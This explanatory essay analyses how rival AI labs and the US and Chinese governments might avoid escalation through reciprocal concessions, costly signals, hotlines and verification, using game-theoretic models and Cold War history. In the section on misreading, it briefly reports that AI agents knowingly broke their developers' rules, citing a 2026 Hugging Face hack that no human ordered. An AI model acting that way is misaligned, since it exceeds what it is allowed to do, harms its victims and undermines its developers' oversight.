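# Reciprocal commitments and direct communication lines between rival AI developers and states

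## Why rivals escalate without wanting to, and what signals and channels are for

Reciprocal commitments and direct communication lines are ways for rivals who distrust each other to prevent their competition from escalating. A reciprocal step is a concession that one side makes and the other answers with something comparable, without a negotiated treaty. A pre-commitment binds one side in advance so that others can plan around it. A direct channel, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, lets rivals reach each other without intermediaries. The nuclear powers tried all of these during the Cold War. AI companies and the governments of the United States and China have begun to use them in the competition to build and deploy the most capable AI systems.

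Escalation here means any step that raises the stakes or the danger, such as a missile strike or a company's decision to release a model with weaker safeguards because a competitor is about to release one. Some escalation is deliberate, but escalation that neither side wanted is more puzzling.

### The security dilemma

The standard account of why rivals escalate without wanting to comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. This is common between states, which have no police above them, but rare within a country, where people can usually protect themselves, for example by putting bars on their windows, without threatening their neighbors.

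Jervis's arms example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid German coasts and cut Germany off from its colonies and trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British concluded that it could only be meant for use against them. Jervis acknowledges that this is not a pure case, because the German fleet really was an instrument against Britain. Still, the British largely failed to see how their own ships looked to Germany.

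Delaying an AI release can have the same double effect. Chinese developers learn much from American models, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and partly by adopting methods that American labs have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers what would happen if American labs held back each new model for an extra six months of safety testing. If learning from American models is worth about six months of progress to China, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change. A delay meant for safety would therefore also slow the rival. A Chinese lab that suspects this was the purpose has a reason to test less and release sooner, and American labs that see it speeding up have a reason to cut their own testing short. This sequence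 is hypothetical, but it requires no motive worse than caution. Jervis called this pattern the spiral model. According to the summary in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article in *World Politics*, states that seek only security can still fuel competition with each other.

### Two games

Game theorists reduce such situations to choices and payoffs. Suppose rivals A and B each choose to restrain themselves or to race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first in each cell and higher numbers are better.

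| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is what a player gets for racing alone: 2 in the assurance game, 4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but who lose the stag if one of them chases a rabbit. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other side will restrain itself. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds one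 half. If A's estimate rises from 40 to 60 percent, that increase in trust is enough to move A from racing to restraint, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint again yields 3*p* on average, but racing yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 more whatever the value of *p*. Even a player who is certain of the rival's restraint does better by racing, so trust only helps an exploiter, the type of rival who would take advantage of the other's restraint. A solution has to change the payoffs. If others have a probability *q* of detecting a player who races alone, and then impose a penalty *f*, racing alone yields 4 − *qf* on average. Once *qf* is greater than 1, the game becomes an assurance game. Jervis notes that players who meet repeatedly without a known end can also treat the prisoner's dilemma much like a stag hunt. This doesn't work if they believe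 that one victory will settle everything.

Jervis thought the fear of restraining alone drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. If the payoff for restraining alone in the assurance game drops from 0 to −8, A needs to be 90 percent sure that B will show restraint, rather than 50 percent, before restraint makes sense. Two security seekers who would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing simply because misplaced trust would be ruinous. Conversely, a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does.

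People disagree about which of the two games describes AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. On that view the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate everyone else. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, arguing that rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers, and that a small lead may not bring domination anyway. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the risk of catastrophe and need not raise the risk of war. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt. They rightly put little weight on the exact numbers,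 because the type of game depends on whether racing alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint.

But governments act on the payoffs they believe in. An official who expects the winner to dominate the loser will still put 4, or 40, in that cell. Much also depends on which outcomes the official includes in the table. Jervis found an older example in a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway contest with Russia near the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum ranked three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It favored building, but it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

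### Three causes, three remedies

The assurance game models escalation caused by fear of a rival's intentions. As a remedy, theorists and diplomats propose reciprocal steps, meant to reassure each side that the other will not exploit its restraint. A bare declaration is cheap talk, since an exploiter could make it just as easily, so much of the theory concerns costly signals, which an exploiter would lose too much by imitating.

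Evidence does not always reduce fear, however. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian concludes that they implicitly treat a larger lead as always better. Jervis had argued more generally that leaders of states act on how vulnerable they feel and differ in how much security they demand. If the American demand for security has no limit, no Chinese concession can satisfy it. Export controls on chips and barriers to distillation, the means of widening the lead, are also what a Chinese security seeker would find threatening.

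Misreading is a separate problem because it concerns an event more than a rival's character. In a crisis that demands a quick decision, one side mistakes an accident for an attack, or an exercise for a mobilization. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to expect more of these mistakes as AI advances. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals may estimate the balance of power differently and both expect to win. A secret cyberattack may have crippled one side without its knowledge before a confrontation starts. Officials would also have to decide under time pressure, amid huge streams of AI-generated data.

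AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make misreading more likely because an intrusion that no human ordered can leave the same evidence as a deliberate attack. Rendall and colleagues cite systems that knowingly broke their developers' rules, as in the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. In such a case, the developer may not yet know what happened when the victim calls.

The proposed remedy for misreading is a direct channel, over which one side can say that something was an accident, or ask whether it was. An incident channel, such as the one Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026, carries only warnings of accidents, malfunctions and misuse. Either side can lie over a channel, and using one takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that hotline calls become less effective at calming a crisis as military decisions get faster.

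Sometimes, though, a rival wants to win. Reassurance then gives that rival an advantage, and there is no misunderstanding for a telephone call to clear up. The proposed remedy is a binding commitment with verification, meaning any method by which one side can check that the other is keeping its promise. Verification alone is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, though advocates often speak as if it were, because racing is worth 4 to a side that knows its rival is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which supplies information, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs by penalizing a breach. They add that concrete proposals for enforcement between major AI powers are scarce, and offer severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

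It is hard to tell from outside whether a rival is racing out of fear or ambition, because the behavior looks much the same. A state can also have both motives, as Germany did when it built its fleet. Choosing a remedy therefore requires guessing the rival's motives. That is a good reason to begin with steps small enough that the harm from a wrong guess would be tolerable, or with conditional commitments, which take effect only if the rival does the same.

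### Trust and checking

People use the word "trust" for both a belief about what a rival wants (trust in intentions) and a belief about what the rival is doing (verified confidence). Verified confidence rests on evidence that would probably look different if the rival were cheating. A government can have plenty of this confidence while thinking the worst of the rival's intentions.

Trust in a rival's intentions does not last long. Jervis pointed out that leaders can change their minds or be replaced, and that they cannot bind their successors or even themselves. An inspection arrangement can outlast the people who agreed to it, but inspectors may learn secrets they were not meant to learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a central obstacle for AI. They expect large computing clusters to be relatively easy to monitor, but concede that more efficient algorithms could let a developer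 build very capable systems in ways that are harder to detect.

### The rivals in late 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta as well. Estimates of China's lag range from about six months, in ChinaTalk, to nine, in Tom's Hardware. These figures are rough. The index had recently changed its method, and some of the tests it added put Chinese models slightly further behind.

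Whether the two governments are racing is less clear. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, at least in public, and they take Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that American policy has not been consistent either. They worry that talk of a race could provoke one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, influenced by industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. People inside the companies sound more certain. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Both accounts can be right if the companies are racing one another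 and the governments are only partly involved. Commitments between labs would then address a different rivalry from commitments between governments.

Diplomats built hotlines for military crises in which two governments command their own forces and usually know whose missiles are whose. AI competition involves more parties, which makes restraint harder. If a lab believes that each of five rivals will hold back with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 59 percent. Private ownership also limits what each party can promise. A president can order a bomber home but may have no power to halt a company's training run, and no company can make commitments on behalf of its government. Attribution is harder too, because when a Chinese lab suddenly improves, American rivals may be unable to tell whether the cause was its own research, distillation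 or theft.

AI develops so quickly that a promise about one particular model can be out of date within months. But a leader with a margin of six or nine months, like Jervis's well-protected state, is secure enough to wait and see what the follower does. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. The leader loses that security if AI systems begin to automate AI research and a lead of a few months becomes decisive.

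### Kinds of evidence

Five bodies of evidence bear on whether the proposed remedies work. Formal models show what rational rivals would do under stated assumptions. Laboratory experiments can assign concessions at random, but the stakes are small. The history of the nuclear powers involves high stakes but has no control group. Crisis simulations place people or language models in invented emergencies. The record of AI developers and governments is the most direct evidence but also the shortest. Assessing each kind of evidence requires knowing what was tried, what it was compared with, and what resulted. The comparison is usually the hard part, since a crisis that ended peacefully with a hotline in place might have ended peacefully without one.

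## Models of when a conciliatory signal is believed

Suppose an AI developer announces that it will spend three extra months testing its next model, and invites its rivals to do the same. A developer that means to keep its word would say this, but so would one that hopes to release first while the others are still testing. The announcement therefore gives rivals no reason to change their minds about which kind of developer they face, and if they were already going to race, they still will. Signaling theorists have tried to work out what an actor seeking security could say or do that an actor seeking to exploit its rivals would not copy.

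### When words are enough

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines cheap talk as unmediated, nonbinding conversation that has no effect on the payoffs. Such talk can still be useful if the speaker and the listener want similar things. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both sides rank the possible outcomes in the same order whatever the facts are, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk achieves nothing in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed this contrast in 1960.

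Most rivals have interests that are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case. A speaker knows a quantity that the listener does not, and in equilibrium the speaker effectively reports only the range it falls into.

Rivals can exchange rough warnings even when their interests are too far apart for exact ones. Suppose an AI company knows the severity of an accident on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rival government considers every value equally likely. The government wants to take precautions that match the severity, while the company wants them to be 10 points weaker. Exact reports wouldn't last. After an accident of severity 60 the company would report 50, the government would learn to add 10, and the company would then lower its reports further. But the company can truthfully report whether the severity is above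 or below 70. The government then sets precautions at 85 or 35, the middle of each band. After an accident of severity 80 the company would like precautions of 70, and since 85 is closer to that than 35, it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted precautions only 2 points weaker, its reports could distinguish up to five bands. If it wanted them 25 or more points weaker, the government could learn nothing from its reports.

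Promises of restraint are harder to believe because a side that plans to race also gains by making them. In the assurance game from the previous section, A gets 2 from racing if B restrains and only 1 if B races. Even a security seeker that has decided to race, perhaps because it doubts B, would therefore gain by promising restraint if that led B to hold back. An exploiter would gain more. Words work better when rivals have already decided to cooperate and need to settle details, such as when a pause begins or which models it covers, because a misunderstanding would hurt both.

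Aumann and Hart prove that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. Patell and Guest (2026) make a more practical version of this point in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI. They regard sustained diplomacy as evidence about American intentions, though noisy evidence, because officials have strategic reasons for what they say.

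Some statements fall between cheap talk and disclosures that the listener can check, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the two ends of a continuum. When the listener can check disclosures, the speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. Other people's reactions can also make a statement more than cheap talk. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models leaders who can reveal that they are trustworthy just by saying that they intend to cooperate. This works if firms under intense competition make sufficiently costly adjustments because they expect the cooperation.

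### Sinking costs and tying hands

If words alone are not believed, a side can try to make its message costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to do this. They can sink costs up front, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by creating audience costs, such as losing votes, that they will suffer if they fail to follow through. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as a distinction between signaling and commitment, since a sunk cost can reveal what a state already wants, while tied hands change what it will want to do. The idea of tying hands goes back to Schelling, who used game theory to explain how the United States could make its threats of war credible (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

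Tying hands means ensuring that the sender would lose a lot by backing down from a threat or, in the case of a reassurance, by exploiting the other side's restraint. The assurance payoffs show that this difference changes which kind of loss is useful as a signal.

Suppose A knows that B is a security seeker. B doesn't know A's type, but puts the probability that A is also a security seeker at *p*. B expects a security seeker to restrain and an exploiter to race, so, as the assurance game showed, B will restrain only if *p* is at least one half. At *p* = 0.3, B races. A then does best to race as well, and both get a payoff of 1, even if A is a security seeker.

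If A makes a concession before the two sides choose, and it convinces B, a security-seeking A gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. An exploiter would race against a restrained B and get 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3. The concession therefore separates the two types only if making it lowers a security seeker's payoff by less than 2 and an exploiter's by more than 3.

A concession that imposes the same loss on both types cannot convince B that A is not the exploiter. If the loss were below 2, both types would make the concession, so B's estimate would stay at 0.3. Between 2 and 3, only the exploiter would make it, and above 3, neither would. The signal depends on the difference between the two types' losses, so B can learn nothing from even an enormous sacrifice. A one-off inspection of A's data centers might be more convincing than a large donation to safety research. Any company would lose some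 trade secrets in the inspection, but a company with a covert project in the building would also lose the project.

Patell and Guest also conclude that sunk costs would not credibly signal restraint by a United States that might gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Whether restrained or aggressive, the United States would want to keep rivals from attacking it before it gained that advantage. An aggressive United States would gain more from the delay because it intends to use the advantage afterward, so it would be willing to incur any sunk cost that a restrained one would.

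Tied hands can work even if B never learns A's type. Suppose A accepts a penalty that it is certain to incur if it races while B restrains. As with the penalty for cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, anything above 1 deters even an exploiter. The difficulty is finding a large enough penalty. If an exploiter values racing alone at 40, the penalty has to exceed 37.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

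The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied cases where neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The central result of his paper *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, develops the idea in a two-round game, which Yoder and Haynes describe in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

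Each player knows its own type and has a level of trust, *t*, the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker. In the first round, both choose simultaneously whether to restrain or race. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust, and chooses again. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a factor *α*, so if *α* is 0.2, a fifth as much is at stake in the first round as in the second.

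Yoder and Haynes give a security seeker the assurance payoffs, each reduced by one: 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for racing alone, 0 for mutual racing and −1 for restraining alone. Their exploiter gets 2 for racing alone and 1 for mutual restraint, with the other two payoffs unchanged.

If trust is fairly high and the first-round stakes are low, both security seekers and exploiters show restraint in the first round, so neither side can infer the other's type from it. The exploiters then race in the second round. If trust is low and the stakes are high, everyone races from the start. If trust and stakes are both low, exploiters sometimes imitate security seekers, who then sometimes trust them. When trust is low, the two types consistently act differently in the first round only if the stakes are intermediate.

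Racing always earns an exploiter 1 more than restraint in a single round, so first-round restraint lowers its payoff by *α*. Restraint also gives it a probability *t* of fooling a security seeker, whom it can then exploit for 2, so it will race openly if *α* is greater than 2*t*. For a security seeker, first-round restraint gains 1 if the other side restrains and loses 1 if the other side races, which is an expected loss of *α*(1 − 2*t*) when *t* is below one half. It also has a probability *t* of reaching mutual restraint in the second round, again worth 2, so it will take the risk if *α*(1 − 2*t*) is less than 2*t*.

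With trust at 0.3, both conditions hold for any *α* between 0.6 and 1.5. Kydd claims that a suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other, so lower trust calls for smaller first steps. This holds for these payoffs, but the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. With trust at 0.1, the first issue must matter between 20 and 25 percent as much as the second, and diplomats and executives can't measure stakes that finely.

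The claim also depends on the exploiter gaining no more from the other side's trust than a security seeker does, and here both gain 2. In the earlier example, where the exploiter gained 3, the first condition becomes *α* greater than 3*t*. The range of *α* then shrinks to between 0.9 and 1.5 at a trust of 0.3, and disappears below a trust of one sixth. This matters for AI because people most worried about a race tend to assume that the winner's prize is very large.

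### Osgood's rules

Four decades earlier, the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical strategy for two distrustful nuclear powers. He called it GRIT, short for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction: one side makes a series of small, announced concessions and invites the other to respond. Kennedy's exchange of gestures with Moscow in 1963 later seemed to bear Osgood out. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American Northwest, quotes six of the rules for such initiatives from Osgood's 1962 book. In paraphrase, the side that begins should:

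1. match the risk of each step to how far the opponent has reciprocated;
2. vary the steps by field and by place;
3. keep the opponent from predicting a step before its announcement;
4. sincerely intend to reduce tension;
5. announce each step publicly before carrying it out, as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite a response;
6. continue for a considerable time, whether or not the opponent responds at once.

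Kydd's model supports matching risk to reciprocation, since rivals can move to larger stakes once they have identified each other as trustworthy. But it also sets a minimum size for the first step, which these rules lack. At a trust of 0.3, exploiters would sometimes take a first step worth less than 0.6 of the main issue, hoping to cheat later. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who wants Washington and Moscow to revive GRIT, acknowledges a similar criticism by Wheeler. GRIT does not ensure that a rival who reciprocates small steps will be trustworthy when the stakes are higher, and the temptation to cheat increases with each round.

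Fearon's distinction gives some support to announcing an initiative publicly, because the announcement ties the announcer's hands if an audience would punish a retreat. The invitation to reciprocate is cheap talk, but it is useful because a willing rival learns from it what response would count. An opponent can't observe whether the initiative is sincere. Osgood thought that insincerity would soon become apparent to everyone, but an exploiter that loses little by taking the early steps can keep appearing sincere until there is something worth taking.

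Persisting without a response is the hardest rule to reconcile with the model. If the stakes are in the range that separates the types, one refusal shows that the other side is an exploiter, and further restraint only benefits it. If the stakes were too high for the level of trust, though, a refusal reveals little, because a frightened security seeker would also have refused. A smaller second offer is then reasonable. Burgess and Burgess, who write about conflict resolution, describe GRIT in roughly this way, with a second or even a third attempt if the opponent ignores an initiative. Osgood seems to have seen the danger of exploitation. Bidgood notes that Osgood's 1980 list of ten criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first.

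### Costly signals about AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. It describes four kinds of cost, and Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) explains where the four come from. Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two properties in every possible way produces two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs.

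| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the price? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
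| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can recover some of the price | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can examine |

CSET defines costly signals as those for which the sender pays a price if it breaks its promise. Strictly, that fits only tied hands and reducible costs, which also look the most promising for reassurance. Sunk costs, such as the money spent on a testing facility, are the same for a security seeker and an exploiter, and both may want the facility for their own products. Patell and Guest think installment costs fail for the same reason. Chip accounting may be an exception, but its value comes from what the records show. An exploiter that trained a forbidden model would have to explain the missing computing power, so the records burden it more than an honest developer.

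A public commitment to test models is credible only to the extent that some audience would punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Foreign governments might have lost the power to punish a breach by the time it happened.

Another weakness of investing in interpretable models is that the developer may recover the money through more reliable products whether or not it holds back in a race. The investment would reassure a rival only if recovering the money depended on restraint. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only by honoring its commitment. In the worked example, a deposit worth more than 1 would be enough. Patell and Guest concede that nothing like this is a normal policy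 tool, and that even a large deposit might be too small compared with the gains from dominance.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. Raising the signal's cost from 0 to 2 on a ten-point scale made the threat significantly more credible only when the cost was reducible, in which case the average rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04. A reducible cost of 10 raised it to 4.95, while a sunk cost of 10 raised the rating from 3.42 to 4.27. The experiment tested only threats, so the results don't show that a sunk cost can convince a rival of peaceful intentions. They do suggest that small gestures often fail to persuade unless the sender visibly stands to recover something by keeping its word.

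Patell and Guest identify two further problems that AI makes worse. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the promiser may be far stronger. A fine that seems huge now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. The second, the type shift problem, builds on Jervis's point that leaders can change, adding that overwhelming power may itself make them more aggressive. Kydd's two-round game assumes that a player's type stays fixed, so a cautious rival would learn less from even a perfect first-round signal than the model implies.

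The most ambitious answer would be to remove the option of attack, for instance by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help design weapons for dominating other countries. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers can't yet make refusals that reliable. Rivals would also need to confirm that the known systems have this property and that no secret systems exist.

However, a signal may not have to reassure a rival fully. The rival may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival puts these probabilities at, say, 30, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the previous ones hold, it sees a 6 percent chance of disaster. A signal that halves the last probability lowers that chance to 3 percent, which might be enough to avert a preventive war even though the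 rival remains suspicious.

It is also unclear whose signal counts. CSET notes that private companies lead much of AI development and may have interests that conflict with their governments'. Foreign observers may not distinguish the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's boast about winning could therefore undo a diplomat's reassurance. CSET expects commitments to be more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages.

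### Concessions that rivals explain away

Jervis argued in 1970 that states can be expected to discount, at least partly, any signal that a bluffer could also have sent. A suspicious government can dismiss almost any concession as no evidence of good intentions, on the grounds that the rival was too weak to do otherwise or is trying to lull its opponents.

The effect depends on how likely B thinks an exploiter would have been to make the same concession. Suppose B starts with *p* = 0.3 and is sure that a security seeker would have made it. If B thinks an exploiter would have done so with probability *e*, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*e*). The new estimate is at least one half only if *e* is about 0.43 or less. If B believes that weakness would have forced either type to concede, *e* is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.3.

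Several concessions can together persuade B even if none would alone. If *e* is 0.7 each time, the first raises the estimate to 0.38, the second to 0.47 and the third to 0.56, which is enough for B to restrain itself. But this works only if B would need a different explanation to dismiss each concession. If a single explanation, such as a chip shortage, accounts for all three, the second and third add nothing. This is a good argument for Osgood's advice to vary the steps, and for making concessions when visibly not under pressure.

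Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions, expect leaders to discount even good evidence. Kydd replies that a rational leader can't ignore a move that exploiters would avoid. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Participants' trust rose more after restraint when the stakes were higher, as the model predicts. They were right to respond this way, because the share of conciliatory first moves made by security seekers rose from under 60 percent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 percent at the highest.

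But the students cooperated much less than the model predicts. At the lowest level of trust, one third, pairs of security seekers failed to reach mutual restraint 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had claimed that low initial trust need not prevent reassurance, but in this experiment it often did. The students faced clear payoffs, known probabilities and no propaganda, so governments could easily do worse.

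### Concessions that invite exploitation

A concession can also be dangerous because the other side believes it. An exploiter that learns it faces a security seeker knows it can take advantage of that state's restraint. Offensive realists combine this objection with the previous one and call the result a Goldilocks problem. When a state is vulnerable, a convincing concession is too risky to make. When the state is safe, an exploiter in its position would make the same concession and wait for a better opportunity. On this view, the conditions for a credible signal rarely if ever occur.

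Kydd answers that the sender can choose the stakes. With trust at 0.3 and *α* at 1, a security seeker that restrains first has a 70 percent chance of losing 1 because the rival races. If the rival is also a security seeker, the sender gains 1 in the first round and 2 in the second. The expected gain is 0.2, so restraint is worthwhile on average, but the sender will usually lose. A leader who would have to explain that loss to voters or shareholders may still decline to restrain first.

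Patell and Guest reply to a cruder version of the objection, that a state should never make concessions to adversaries. They argue that the United States would reassure rivals for its own benefit, because a preventive war with a near-equal would do great harm to the country even if it won. At times during the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than to be able to win a nuclear war.

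Kydd's favorable bet relies on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The first is that each side sees what the other did before choosing again, but a developer might hide a training run for months. The second is that losing the opening round leaves a player no weaker in the next. If AI systems speed up AI research, a developer that holds back for a few months while its rival does not could permanently lose ground. Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance remains possible while power is shifting, but they also describe such shifts as an additional barrier to credible signals.

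## Models of commitments and shared information in an AI race

Signaling models describe how one rival can show another what kind of rival it is. A race creates a danger that remains even when both sides know this about each other. If the first developer to finish gets most of the benefit, each can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions, and a resulting accident may harm everyone. Several models cover how much safety rivals give up under this pressure, and whether sharing information or making promises would lead them to give up less.

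### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and an upper limit µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

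A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, for teams that don't care who wins, to 1, for teams that find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can draw level by choosing *s* − 0.2 and overtake by going slightly lower. Overtaking would give the follower an average payoff of about *s* − 0.2, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *es* is greater than 0.2. When enmity is 1, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to deter the follower, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A leader that was ahead by 1 could take every precaution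 and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Upper limit of capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, each increase in what teams know makes a disaster more likely. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are behind. Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When teams know everything, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close, however capable they both are.

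The last row is an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more in such cases and to keep their knowledge private when enmity or the importance of skill is higher. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust the teams would need for any agreement.

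### When openness helps

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the leader can lose. Its key variable is decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 percent at a decisiveness of 10.

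More decisive races are usually more dangerous because states gain more by cutting corners on safety. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, states were safer knowing only their own capabilities when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer knowing each other's when it was lower. When decisiveness is low, a small lead guarantees little, so closely matched rivals have less reason to skimp on safety. Openness also shows a weak state how far behind it is, so it may give up the race instead of gambling to catch up.

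Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible disclosure of the true Soviet numbers might have prevented this buildup, although a government trying to look strong had little reason to provide it. In the satellite race, information about a rival's progress sped up the competition. Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American program only after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and an American satellite followed within four months.

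These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik in October 1957, so it is hard to separate the effect of the launch from that of the boast.

Nobody knows how decisive an AI race would be. If AI systems automated AI research, the race could be very decisive. In that case, the model implies that disclosing capabilities would be riskier among the leading American labs, which are close in capability, than between those labs and Chinese labs that are well behind. Exaggerated claims about imminent breakthroughs could also do harm by making rivals believe that a race is more decisive than it is.

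In both models, rivals choose their safety level only once, so neither can slow down after seeing the other do so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

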